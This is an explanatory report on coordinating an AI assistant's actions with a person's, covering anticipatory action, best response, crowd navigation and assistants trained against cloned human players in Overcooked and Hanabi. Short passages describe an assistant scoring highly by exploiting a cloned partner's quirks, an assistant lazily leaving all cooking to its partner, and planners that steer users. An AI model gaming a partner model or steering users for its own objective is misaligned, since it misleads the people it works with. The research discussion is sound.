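# Coordinating an AI assistant's actions with a person's, and acting ahead of the user

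## Joint tasks, policies and what it means to act ahead

Human–AI coordination is the study of how an AI assistant should choose its actions when a person works on the same task. The assistant may be a robot in a workshop, a second player in a computer game or a program that handles email. The useful action depends partly on what the person will do next, which the assistant usually has to guess. It can wait for the person to act and then respond, or it can act on its guess. Research on this choice draws on game theory, planning under uncertainty and experiments in which people work with robots and software.

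*Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007) compares robots that wait with robots that anticipate, using a simulated workshop in which a person and a robot build small carts. A cart has a floor, a body, two axles and four wheels. The person carries the parts to a workbench, and the robot fetches the tool that joins the newest part to the rest: a welder for the body, a rivet gun for an axle, or a wrench of the matching colour for a wheel. Each tool has its own storage place away from the bench, and the robot must return it after use.

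Suppose only the floor lies on the bench and the person has gone for the next part. A robot that waits stays at the bench until she puts down the body, then fetches the welder and welds. If the walk to the welder takes ten seconds each way, the cart makes no progress for twenty seconds. A robot that acts ahead sets off for the welder while she is away. If her trip takes at least twenty seconds, the welder is at the bench when the body arrives and the weld starts at once.

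But she may come back with an axle, and then the robot is holding the wrong tool. It has to return the welder, cross to the rivet gun and come back, which delays work on the cart by thirty seconds if each leg takes ten. If the robot had stood still until she returned, the delay would have been ten seconds shorter.

The robot that stands at the bench is a *reactive assistant*, which moves only after the user has acted or asked. The one that sets off early is an *anticipatory assistant*, which acts on a prediction of what the user will do or need. The early start can save at most the user's *turnaround time*, which is how long she takes to make the next move that matters to the assistant. If she brings the part in three seconds, a head start saves at most three seconds.

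### The task as a decision process

A *state* is a full description of the task at one moment. In the workshop, it covers what is on the bench, where the person and the robot are, and what each of them is holding. Hoffman and Breazeal count 2,160,900 states even in this toy workshop. An *action* is a move an agent can make. The robot has eight actions: going to any of five places, picking up a tool, putting it down and using it. A *reward* is a number that scores how the task is going. In the workshop, it could be the negative of the time taken. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where players receive 20 points for each soup they serve.

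A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Part of the person's policy might be that, when only the floor is on the bench, she brings the body eight times in ten and an axle twice in ten. The policy describes what she does, whether or not she has such a rule in mind.

For a single agent, the standard model that ties these pieces together is the Markov decision process. It contains a transition function, which takes the current state and the agent's action and gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the current state carries all the information the prediction needs, so the history that led to it adds nothing. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, set out a version for several agents who share one utility function, the multi-agent Markov decision process. It consists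 of a set of states, a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and a reward. With one user and one assistant the transition function reads

T(s′ | s, u, a)

which is the probability that the task moves from state s to state s′ when the user takes action u and the assistant takes action a. Both actions sit inside the same function, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from that. The assistant cannot work out where its own action leads until it has some figure for the user's. Fetching the welder leads to a quick weld if she brings the body and to a detour if she brings an axle.

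Hoffman (2010) points out in *Anticipation in Human-Robot Interaction* that the plain model treats each action as a single indivisible step, which forces the two agents to take turns. The workshop simulation therefore gives every change of state a duration, so that one agent can make several moves while the other is still walking. The durations matter because a robot that acts ahead mostly gains time.

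### Common payoff and best response

A *common-payoff task* is one in which both agents receive the same reward, so neither gains from the other's mistake. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009) gives an example in which two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each must choose the left or right side of the road. Both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they choose different sides, so they can crash even though they have no conflict of interest.

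A law would settle the matter. Such imposed conventions are one of the two mechanisms Boutilier discusses, and learning is the other. An assistant and a new user seldom have a law to rely on.

The assumption of a common payoff fits some interactions better than others. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, starts from a more general game in which the person and the robot have separate reward functions, and neither necessarily knows the other's. An autonomous car shares an objective with its passenger but not with the driver in the next lane, who has their own destination. The assumption is easier to defend for an assistant. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, assume that a household robot gets no value of its own from a finished task. It tries to maximize the value of the completed goals minus the effort that the user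 and the robot spend on them. An assistant can share the user's reward in this sense without knowing what it is, because nobody has told it which goal the user is pursuing.

The *best response* is the policy that earns the most reward given the other agent's policy. Write π for the user's policy, σ for the assistant's, and V(σ, π) for the total reward they can expect together. Then σ* is a best response to π if

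V(σ*, π) ≥ V(σ, π) for every policy σ open to the assistant.

In the driving example, neither side of the road is better in itself. Suppose the oncoming driver keeps left with probability 0.8. Keeping left then earns 0.8 on average and keeping right earns 0.2, so left is the best response. If the probability is 0.3, the best response is right.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown observe that an agent who knew how the others were going to play would have a simple problem, because only his own choice would be left to make. The algebra is short. Average the transition function over the user's actions, weighting each by how likely she is to take it:

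T′(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ π(u | s) · T(s′ | s, u, a)

When the transition probabilities account for the person's habits, the assistant faces an ordinary single-agent decision process, which standard methods can solve. Carroll and colleagues do this by placing a learned model of a human player inside the game, treating the model's choices as part of the game's dynamics, and training the assistant there.

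The assistant doesn't know π, so it relies on a *user model*, its estimate of the user's policy. A best response to the user model is a best response to the user only to the extent that the model is accurate. The formula also assumes that π stays fixed as the assistant's policy varies, and this may also be wrong. Dragan stresses that people react to what a robot does, as a driver brakes when another car starts to merge in front.

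An assistant that works out the best joint plan and does its own half can fail when the person doesn't do the other half. In one situation from the Overcooked kitchen, the person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the assistant faces a pot that still needs onions. Because of the kitchen's layout, the best division of labour is for the person to turn round and fill the pot while the assistant serves the soup. But the person seems about to take a plate and serve the soup herself. An assistant that expects her to play optimally keeps walking towards its own plates, so both go after the same soup and nobody fills the pot. The assistant should presumably fill the pot instead, even though that plan is worse than the optimal one.

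### What an assistant may predict

An assistant can predict the user's next action, the goal behind it, or goals she has not yet started to pursue. At the workbench, her next action is to bring the body. The goal behind it is to build a particular thing, which explains a series of her actions. A goal she has not yet started to pursue might be packing the finished carts for delivery, which she does at the end of most afternoons.

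Patel and Chernova separate three problems that call for different evidence. To learn how a user pursues a goal, a robot needs past actions matched to the goals they served. It infers her current goal from her last few actions. For a goal she has not started pursuing, there are no actions to look at, so the robot must rely on habit and context. In their example, the robot can use the time of day to predict that a user will want coffee at eight in the morning, before she starts making it.

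When the assistant is uncertain of the user's goal, it holds a *belief*, a probability for each goal the user may have. It might start by giving a cart and a trolley a probability of one half each, then shift towards the cart when the user picks up a part that only carts need. This shift can be slow when there are many possible goals. Patel and Chernova note that methods of this type help only once the belief has settled on a goal, and by then there may be no time left to act.

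Other methods skip the goal and predict actions directly from routine. They can predict actions minutes or hours ahead, not just seconds, but they don't identify the reason for the action. If the welder breaks, the forecast that she will bring the body is of little use by itself, whereas a robot that has the goal can look for another way to fix the body to the floor.

An assistant can sometimes act ahead without predicting what the user thinks or intends. *Two ways to make your robot proactive*, a 2022 paper, covers reasoning about possible futures as well as reasoning about human intentions. For example, a robot could refill a welding machine's gas because it is running low, whatever the user plans to build next.

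### Preparing, suggesting and executing

Once an assistant has a prediction, it can prepare, suggest or execute. *Preparing* changes only the assistant's own readiness, as when the robot fetches the welder and holds it. *Suggesting* means making a proposal and leaving the decision to the user, as when the robot asks whether the body comes next. *Executing* means carrying out a step of the task itself. A robot that could reach the parts might fetch the body and weld it on while the user was still away.

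Mistakes have different consequences in the three cases. A wrong preparation wastes the assistant's trip and perhaps delays the right tool. A wrong suggestion takes the user's attention. After a wrong execution, somebody has to undo the work, which is hard if the work is a weld. Similarly, an email assistant can draft a reply and hold it back, show the draft to the user, or send it. All three actions may rest on the same prediction, but a level of confidence that justifies drafting may be far too low for sending.

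Researchers sometimes use finer scales. *Does It Affect You?* (2022), a study of a robot tutor, grades the robot's behaviour from "none", where it only reacts, up to "intervention", with several levels between.

The boundaries are not strict either. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) describes a handover in which a man heads for one location, sees the robot moving towards another, and decides to go there instead. The workbench robot can have the same effect. If the person sees it going to get the welder, they can tell which part it predicts they will bring, and may bring that part for this reason. The robot is only preparing, but its movement also works as a suggestion, and the prediction then comes true partly because the robot acted on it.

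### How the words vary

Many sources and products use "proactive" for what this report calls "anticipatory", and some mean more by it. *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (2026), a review of robots in group settings, uses "proactive" for a range of abilities that includes taking charge, anticipatory behaviour and offering help without a command. *Visual Proactivity* distinguishes anticipation, which is predicting what people will do, from proactivity, which also involves taking the initiative and guiding them.

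"Reactive" causes more confusion because its meaning varies. Hoffman applies it to agents that consider only the current state, which is close to how this report uses it. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a reactive robot only answers explicit requests, but the same paper describes an earlier experiment in which a "reactive" robot stepped in without being asked when it detected that the person needed help.

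Patel and Chernova call a robot reactive, the lowest of their three levels of proactivity, when it has been told the goal and has the user's policy. Such a robot could have the right tool ready every time, which would make it an anticipatory assistant under the definition used here, and an unusually well-informed one. In this report, "reactive" means only that the assistant waits, regardless of what it knows.

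Dragan uses "reactive" in yet another sense. In an experiment where a person and a robot divided up a set of targets to visit, the "Reactive" robot recomputed the best joint plan each time the person reached a target. It acted as if the person would follow the best plan and corrected itself when she didn't, so it did not wait in the sense used here. The "Predictive" robot inferred her next target and could change its plan before she got there.

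### When is waiting a mistake?

Waiting is one of the actions in these models. Hoffman and Breazeal's anticipatory robot weighs doing nothing against fetching or returning a tool, and sometimes does nothing. So an assistant that knew the user's exact policy and played a best response to it would do at least as well on average as one that always waited, because it could have chosen to always wait.

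Real assistants lack that guarantee because the user model is partly wrong, and the user may change her habits once the assistant starts acting early. Comparing the assistant only with the person working alone doesn't show whether acting early helps, since an assistant that acts early can be better than no help and still be worse than one that waits.

Two questions remain. Why does the assistant have to fit its actions to the user's instead of just doing its own part well? And when is it better to act on a prediction than to wait for the user to move?

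## Why the other agent cannot be treated as noise

An assistant that averages over the user's possible actions needs a probability for each one. Estimating these probabilities takes data and effort, so designers often use a simpler model of the user. They can treat her as a random disturbance, like the gusts that push a drone off course, or as a moving obstacle whose path depends on the situation but not on anything the assistant does. They can also assume that she is an optimal copy of the assistant and will carry out her half of the best joint plan.

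### Two agents in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot and a user come towards each other in a corridor. As with the two drivers, they score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. The user keeps left 90% of the time when she comes from the lift, and right 90% of the time when she comes from the kitchen. The two cases are equally common, and the robot can see where she came from.

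A robot that treats her as noise uses the same probabilities for left and right wherever she came from. Overall she goes left half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), so the robot has no reason to prefer either side and scores 0.5. Watching her for another month would only confirm the even split. If the robot takes account of where she came from, it can match her habit and score 0.9.

If the robot moves first and steers clearly to one side while she is still some way off, she notices and takes the matching side 95% of the time. The robot then scores 0.95 without needing to know where she came from.

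An optimal-copy model leads to a different error. The plans in which both keep left or both keep right are equally good, so the robot must break the tie, say by always keeping left, and it expects to score 1. If it moves too late for her to react, it scores 0.9 when she comes from the lift and 0.1 when she comes from the kitchen, an average of 0.5.

Write u for the user's choice, c for where she came from and a for the robot's move.

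| How the robot treats the user | Forecast it uses | What it leaves out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbance | u, the same every time | Her habits in each situation | 0.5 |
| Obstacle with its own path | u given c | Her reaction to the robot | 0.9 |
| Optimal copy | Her half of the best joint plan | What she actually tends to do | 0.5 |
| Someone who responds | u given c and a | | 0.95 |

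Only the robot that moves first uses the user's response to its move. The robot that goes by her habits forecasts the same chance that she goes left whichever side it takes, so it can only fit its move to that forecast. The robot that moves first has a separate forecast for each of its possible moves and can choose the move with the best one. Recordings of the user walking the corridor alone could not be used to estimate the 95%, because they don't include the robot's move.

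In the earlier notation, this replaces π(u | s) with π(u | s, a). The old formula also works if the encounter is split into two steps, because the state then includes the robot's visible move when the user chooses.

The response is worth only 0.05 here because the user is already predictable. If the robot could predict her side only 60% of the time from where she came from, moving first would gain 0.35. If she followed the robot's lead only 80% of the time, moving first would do worse than predicting her side from her habits.

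### When a partner's mistake hurts

Programs that learned by playing against copies of themselves have beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games, without playing against people in training. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why assuming that the other player is an optimal copy of the program does little harm in competition but a good deal in cooperation. In each tree the AI moves left or right, and then the human does.

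The first game is *zero-sum*, meaning whatever one player gains, the other loses. The AI goes right and expects 3, because it assumes the human will then choose the branch that is worst for the AI. If the human mistakenly takes the other branch, the AI gets 7.

In the common-payoff game, the AI goes left because that move can lead to the best outcome, worth 8 to both players. It assumes the human will see this too. If the human makes a mistake, both players get 1, the worst result in the tree.

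In the zero-sum game, the AI plans for the opponent's most harmful reply, so it gets at least the value it planned for. In the common-payoff game, it plans for its partner's most helpful reply, so the planned value is the most it can get, and any other reply may leave it with less.

An AI that put the chance of the mistake at p would value the left branch at 8 − 7p. If the right branch offered a safe 5, the AI should choose it once p exceeds 3/7. It can't make this calculation if it assumes that p is zero.

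The optimal-copy model can fail even when the human plays well. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that trained together and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. This convention worked well among the agents, but a strong human player would have no way of knowing it. Carroll and colleagues' own agents had the same problem in Overcooked, where they scored well with copies of themselves and far worse with a simulated human.

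Apparent counterexamples come from the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, where mixed teams of humans and AI agents trained in roughly this way did well. Carroll and colleagues reply that the AI players may have been very good individually. A high team score is weak evidence of coordination when one member could have been responsible for most of it.

### The freezing robot

The moving-obstacle model also has a well-known failure, which Trautman and Krause (2010) call the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. When a robot has to cross a crowd, a standard planner predicts where each pedestrian is going and then looks for a path that avoids them all. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

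The most obvious explanation is uncertainty about where people will walk. A simple predictor assumes that each person keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction, apart from some random acceleration. The region where each person might be grows the further ahead it predicts, and soon the regions cover the whole floor. Engineers therefore built better models of individual walkers or capped the uncertainty.

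Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that reducing uncertainty about where people will walk doesn't address the cause of freezing. The planner scores each path by its length plus penalties for collisions. Even if it knew exactly where everyone was going to walk, each person added to the same floor would leave less free space, and the robot's best remaining path would score worse. Uncertainty worsens the score further, but removing all of it still leaves the robot looking for a gap between paths it assumes are fixed. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) accepts the same conclusion, that even perfect prediction of individuals can't prevent freezing without a model of cooperation.

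When a row of people walks towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that predicts their movements independently of the robot's will expect them to stay that way, find no way through, and send the robot around the outside. That prediction may be accurate for a corridor with no robot in it, but with the robot there, the people would probably move apart to let it pass. In one of Trautman's cafeteria trials, the robot hit a wall while trying to avoid everyone, although people in the same crowd were walking between one another.

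His remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. He starts with a separate prediction for each agent's path f, given the observations z so far, and multiplies them by an interaction term ψ:

p(f_R, f₁, …, f_n | z) ∝ ψ(f_R, f₁, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z) · p(f₁ | z) · … · p(f_n | z)

Here f_R is the robot's path. At each moment, every pair of agents at a distance d from each other contributes to ψ a factor of

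1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

which is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they coincide. The constant α sets how strongly agents avoid one another, and h sets how wide a berth they give. Combinations of paths that bring two agents too close become very improbable, so the predicted paths bend around each other. The robot then follows its own part of the most probable combination.

In this model the robot also makes room for people. Trautman considered predicting the crowd's movement given the robot's path, assuming that everyone gives way to the robot, but rejected this because such a robot would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. If someone keeps walking straight at a robot that uses the joint model, the observations gradually outweigh the expectation that she will step aside, and the robot goes around her.

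Trautman tested several planners over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A planner that predicted people independently was unsafe in 63% of its runs (80 of 126), compared with 19% (21 of 108) for the most developed cooperative planner. *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, reproduces the counts.

Those totals overstate the cooperative planner's advantage, because more of its runs took place in thin crowds. At the lowest densities neither planner had an unsafe run, and at the highest every run was unsafe with both. Applying the cooperative planner's failure rate at each density to the mix of crowds the other planner faced raises its overall rate from 19% to about 32%. With that adjustment, modelling cooperation roughly halves the rate of unsafe runs instead of cutting it by more than two thirds. That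 is still a large effect, but none of the planners was reliable above 0.8 people per square metre.

### Interaction as a game

The general game that Dragan starts from covers the corridor, the crowd and the kitchen. The state x describes the world, the robot and the person. Over a fixed number of time steps the robot takes a sequence of actions a and the person a sequence u. Each has a total reward, summed over the steps:

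R_R(x, a, u; θ_R) for the robot, and R_H(x, a, u; θ_H) for the person.

The parameters θ describe what the person and the assistant each want. Each one's reward depends on both sequences of actions, so neither can choose its best actions without some idea of what the other will do.

Dragan gives three reasons not to have the robot assume that the person solves this game rationally and plays her part of the solution. First, the computation is intractable. Second, when the two rewards differ, the game will have many *equilibria*, pairs of policies that are each a best response to the other, and the robot can't tell which one the person has in mind. Identical rewards don't remove this problem, since both-left and both-right are equilibria of the corridor. Third, people don't make everyday decisions by solving games. Dragan and her collaborators therefore tried several approximations.

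The simplest treats the person as a perfect collaborator who shares the robot's reward R:

(a*, u*) = the pair (a, u) that maximizes R(x, a, u)

Under the optimal-copy assumption, the robot plans as though it controlled the person's body as well as its own. People depart from the plan almost at once, so the robot has to keep replanning, as the "Reactive" robot did in the experiment with shared targets. Among the 234 online participants, teams finished significantly faster with the Reactive robot than with one that kept its original plan.

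Replanning doesn't always make up for a bad assumption, however. In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues' joint planner replanned after every move and still did badly with a simulated human. A bad assumption probably does more harm in Overcooked because two cooks can block each other's way, while two players visiting separate targets can't.

A second approximation assumes the person is short-sighted. She takes whichever action looks best at the moment, given what the robot is doing, and the robot plans with that in mind. Someone taking a mug from a robot tends to grasp it in whatever way is most comfortable right then, even if she will have to twist her arm or change her grip to put it on a shelf. A robot that predicts this can hold the mug so that the comfortable grasp also works well for putting it on the shelf.

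For driving, the researchers dropped the shared reward. The other driver has her own reward function, which the robot car has learned from driving data, and she plays a best response to whatever the car does:

u*(a) = the u that maximizes R_H(x, a, u)

a* = the a that maximizes R_R(x, a, u*(a))

In the second line, the person's actions are a function of the robot's. This extends the reasoning of the corridor robot that commits first to a whole sequence of moves. Dragan notes that cars treating people as obstacles may never merge onto a highway and can get stuck at four-way stops, which is the freezing robot problem. A car that plans with her model sometimes merges in front of a driver who has room to slow down. At an intersection it may back up a little, which makes it safer for the other driver to go first.

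Trautman's warning about robots that expect everyone to give way also applies here, though less strongly, because Dragan's driver yields only if it suits her by her own reward function. A lot therefore depends on whether the car has that function right. In a driving simulator, the robot car got significantly higher reward using this model than it did treating people as obstacles. But that reward measures how well the car met its own objective, and the other driver may not have been better off. An assistant that plans around a user's reactions can also steer the user.

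### Joint plans and individual plans

Philosophers and psychologists reached a related view by studying how people act together. Strangers who pass on a busy pavement without colliding adjust to each other, but they are not going for a walk together. The philosopher Michael Bratman tried to define the difference in his 1992 paper on shared cooperative activity. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists the features Bratman requires. The partners respond to one another, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it. Their subplans also have to mesh. Two people may both intend to build a cart together, but if one means to start with the body and the other with the axles, they don't yet have a workable plan.

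Bratman thinks ordinary individual intentions are enough for joint activity, without a group mind, provided their contents interlock. For example, each partner intends that the two of them build a cart, partly by way of the other's intention that they do so. Some philosophers find this insufficient and add a special collective attitude or a set of mutual obligations. They disagree with Bratman about what joint activity involves beyond individual actions. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* reports broad agreement across philosophy, AI and cognitive science that joint activity is more than the sum of its members' individual actions and requires coordination, which usually includes communication.

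Grosz (1996) argued in *Collaborative Systems* that engineers must design collaboration into a system from the start because they cannot patch it on later. The freezing robot is a good example. Better predictions of individual walkers were a patch, and the robot still froze in dense crowds because its model did not account for people making room. This is only one example, though, and Dragan's experiment with the shared targets points the other way, since frequent replanning made a crude model of the partner useful.

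Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006) complained in *Joint action* that cognitive neuroscience had mostly studied individuals in isolation. Their review proposes mechanisms by which people acting together share representations of a task, predict each other's actions, and integrate the predicted effects of their own and their partner's actions.

An independent forecast of another agent's action leaves out integration, which is working out the combined effect of that action and one's own. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, the one at the bottom may correctly predict that her partner is about to step down, but she also needs to work out what happens to the sofa if she steps at the same moment. Similarly, in the transition function T(s′ | s, u, a), the next state s′ depends on the current state s and both agents' actions, u and a.

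If people do all this with human partners, they will presumably try it with an assistant. The user will form expectations of what the assistant is about to do, and those expectations will shape her actions. This does not show that a robot needs intentions in Bratman's sense, since the corridor robot works with a single conditional probability and no commitment to anyone.

### Where a simpler model is enough

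An assistant loses little by using a simple model of the user when she barely reacts to what it does, or when her actions barely affect how well its choice turns out. Suppose that, for a single decision, the assistant uses one fixed forecast of the user's action, and its actual choice shifts her probabilities away from that forecast by at most ε. Suppose also that, whatever the assistant does, her action can change the reward by at most δ. Then the assistant misjudges the value of each option by at most εδ. It may overrate the option it picks by that much and underrate the best option by the same amount, so it loses at most 2εδ.

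If the user changes her behaviour in at most one case in ten and her action moves the reward by at most a tenth of a point, the assistant can lose at most 0.02 by treating her as noise. Small losses can add up over a long task, so the calculation is less reassuring there. In the corridor, both effects are large. The outcome depends on which side she chooses, and when she comes from the lift, a robot that steers right early raises the chance that she goes right from 10% to 95%.

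Delivering parts to a person is the standard case where a fixed forecast works well. In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) observe that predicting the person and then responding works very well when the robot assists by bringing things on time and otherwise keeping out of the way. In that case, the person's order of work hardly depends on the robot. The method fails when the two have equal roles, as drivers and pedestrians do. Even an assisting robot should not treat the person as pure noise, because it must predict which part they need next.

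The moving-obstacle model also works in sparse crowds. Trautman accepts that keeping uncertainty low is enough there, because free space remains whether or not anyone makes room. Better use of individual predictions may extend the model to denser crowds. *Frozone* (2020) describes a robot that tracks pedestrians, predicts their positions and classifies each one as likely or unlikely to cause freezing, so that it can avoid freezing in advance.

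Treating agents as independent can greatly reduce computation. Trautman and Patel consider agents that can each move in eight directions at every time step. With three agents and four steps, there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, joint futures. If the agents move independently, the planner can handle each one's 4,096 futures separately, for a total of 12,288. Practical methods use approximations to avoid listing every joint future, but the approximations can fail.

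A more elaborate model may also work worse with real people than in simulation. Bansal and colleagues had a person and a robot each control a simulated arm in a shared space, with separate objects to pick up. One robot was defensive and planned for the worst the person might do. Another was selfish and assumed she would get out of its way. A third inferred from her movements which equilibrium she favoured, and adapted. With simulated humans, this adaptive robot had fewer than half the collisions of the best alternative. With six real participants, it triggered more safety stops than either of the other two. The defensive robot was safer, but the task took 36% longer with it than with the selfish one.

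Six people are too few for a significance test, and the robot's ability to act faster than the participants may also have affected the result. But Bansal and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits the theory. Over repeated trials, safety stops became rarer with the two rigid robots, apparently because participants had learned what to expect from the robots and worked around them. Participants had more difficulty learning the habits of a robot that kept adapting to them.

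## Learning how people play and training an assistant against the model

An assistant needs an estimate of a user's habits before it can plan around them. The most direct way to get one is to record people doing the task and fit a model to what they did. Carroll and colleagues did this in Overcooked, building a simulated player from recorded games and then training an assistant to work with it. Later researchers have tried either to fix this method or to do without the recordings.

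### The kitchen

In the simplified game, two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with the square in front of them, for example to pick up an onion or drop it in a pot. Carroll and colleagues used five kitchens, each difficult in a different way.

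| Kitchen | Coordination problem | Recorded games kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Two cooks in a tight space collide easily | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different job | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to circulate without meeting head-on | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round, but this isn't obvious | 15 |

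The recordings came from pairs of online workers, who played about 1,200 steps per game. Carroll and colleagues threw out games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone.

### Cloning a player

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy on recorded human actions using supervised learning. The first step is to split each game into two records, one for each cook, because the model has to imitate a single player.

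Next, the researchers describe every moment of play in numbers, called features. Carroll and colleagues chose 64 by hand. These include the positions, relative to the player, of the other cook and the nearest onion, dish, soup and serving counter. Separate entries cover the nearest pot at each stage, from empty to ready. The choice of features matters a lot with so few games, because a model given only the raw grid would have to learn from those same games what a half-full pot is and why it matters.

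A classifier then learns to predict the action from the features. Here it was a small neural network that outputs a probability for each of the six actions. Training adjusts its parameters θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimizing

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ(uₜ | φ(sₜ))

where φ(sₜ) stands for the features at step t and uₜ for what the person did. If the network gave her action a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the loss. If it gave her action only 0.05, the step adds 3.0.

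The finished clone can produce an action in any state, but it is less reliable in states that no recorded player reached. Some clones repeatedly walked into the other cook, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone act at random after three steps in the same position.

### Training with the clone

*Best-response training* puts the clone into the simulated kitchen as the second cook. At every step, the assistant picks an action and the clone draws one from its probabilities. The assistant learns by reinforcement, playing a very large number of games and gradually becoming more likely to take the actions that led to more reward.

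Making the clone part of the kitchen differs from treating the person as noise, because the clone's actions depend on the state, which the assistant's moves change. The clone usually goes for another onion when the pot holds two, and for a dish once it holds three. An assistant that adds the third onion therefore makes it likely that a dish will arrive in time for the soup, and after enough games it learns to count on this. If the clone were noise, it would fetch dishes equally often whatever was in the pot, and the assistant would have nothing to learn about how its own move affects the clone.

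The clone does have one rigidity that people lack, since its habits never change, however long it plays with the same partner.

When the assistant trained directly against a competent clone, it often learned to let the clone do all the cooking, because early in training it could earn some reward just by staying out of the way. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, Carroll and colleagues therefore trained the assistant with copies of itself first, so that it learned to cook, and then gradually replaced the copies with the clone.

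### What happened in the five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues compared this assistant with several built without a human model. One was trained by self-play and another by *population-based training*, in which three agents trained together and altered copies of the best periodically replaced the worst. They also tested the joint planner from the previous section and the clone itself, acting as the assistant.

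To test all the agents, the researchers trained another clone, the "proxy human", on the second half of the recordings. When paired with the proxy human, the agents that had trained only with copies of themselves or with one another struggled to match the first clone, which only imitates people, including their mistakes. The assistant trained with the first clone did better than all of these, but worse than an assistant trained with the proxy human itself. That gap gives some idea of how much an inaccurate user model reduces performance.

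The planner needed so much computation that it could run in only two kitchens. It did well with an exact model of its partner, but when it used the clone as its model and played with the proxy human, it got stuck, often for the rest of the game. To keep the search manageable, Carroll and colleagues had both cooks always take their most probable action. Suppose the planner predicts that its partner will step out of a doorway, so it waits, but the proxy human's most probable action is to stand still. Nothing in the kitchen has changed, so both cooks keep making the same choices. The planner has no way to revise its model after a wrong prediction. A little randomness in either cook's actions would normally break the loop.

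Carroll and colleagues then tested the agents with 60 real people, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the assistant trained on the clone beat the agents trained by self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01). It was ahead of both in three kitchens and about level with the better of them in the other two.

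These figures leave out 41 games, including many in which users mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would break. With all games included, the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06), and the overall effect drops to F(2,250) = 4.10, which gives p ≈ .018, although the paper reports p < .01. The result therefore depends partly on excluding uncooperative players, which is reasonable in a study of cooperation but less so if the aim is to predict how an assistant will fare with the public.

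The differences between kitchens fit the idea that a better model of people produces a better assistant. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones were very poor models of people, and the assistant trained on them did less well. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where the model was good, people scored higher with this assistant than with another human. The assistant was also somewhat more flexible than self-play agents. In Coordination Ring, those agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly bumped into people going the other way. The assistant trained on the clone tended to follow the person's direction when it carried onions, but kept to the shorter path when it was fetching soup.

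Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes the assistant to a wider range of situations, and that variety may be what helps, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training a single self-play agent on arbitrary kitchens to see whether the variety alone made up the difference. Other researchers ran a version of this test six years later.

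### What goes wrong with clones

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, had far more data, about 240,000 two-player games of the card game Hanabi from a gaming website. Their clone predicted 64% of the moves in games it hadn't seen, but they still describe several problems with the method.

Clones tend to have middling skill. A single clone of thousands of players blends good ones with bad ones, and according to Hu and colleagues it often plays worse than the average of the people it copies. Their own clone was an exception, averaging 19.7 points out of 25 when paired with a copy of itself, against 15.9 in the games it learned from. They had it always take its most probable move, which removes occasional blunders. But pairs of human experts in their study averaged 23, so the clone was still a poor guide to how a strong partner plays.

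The assistant may also overfit to the clone. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the score, including odd moves that happen to make this particular network play better. An assistant trained as a best response to the Hanabi clone averaged 23.2 points with it. Hu and colleagues suspect that it scored so high with a mediocre partner partly by exploiting the clone's quirks. A person who sees the same odd moves may decide that the assistant makes no sense and start playing differently, or give up.

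Their remedy builds on piKL, a method of searching for good moves without straying far from human ones. The search takes each legal move and plays out the rest of the game many times to estimate the move's value, Q. Then piKL weighs this against how often people make the move. If h is everything the player has seen so far, the probability of move a is

P(a) ∝ π_BC(a | h) · exp(Q(h, a) / λ)

where π_BC is the clone. When λ is large, the values hardly matter and the agent plays like the clone. When λ is small, the search takes over.

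Suppose people make the usual move 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, and the search scores the rare move one point higher. The agent then chooses the rare move 11% of the time at λ = 10 and 23% at λ = 1. If the usual move is instead four points worse than the rare one, the agent chooses the rare move 86% of the time at λ = 1. So the agent mostly follows human habits unless they lose many points.

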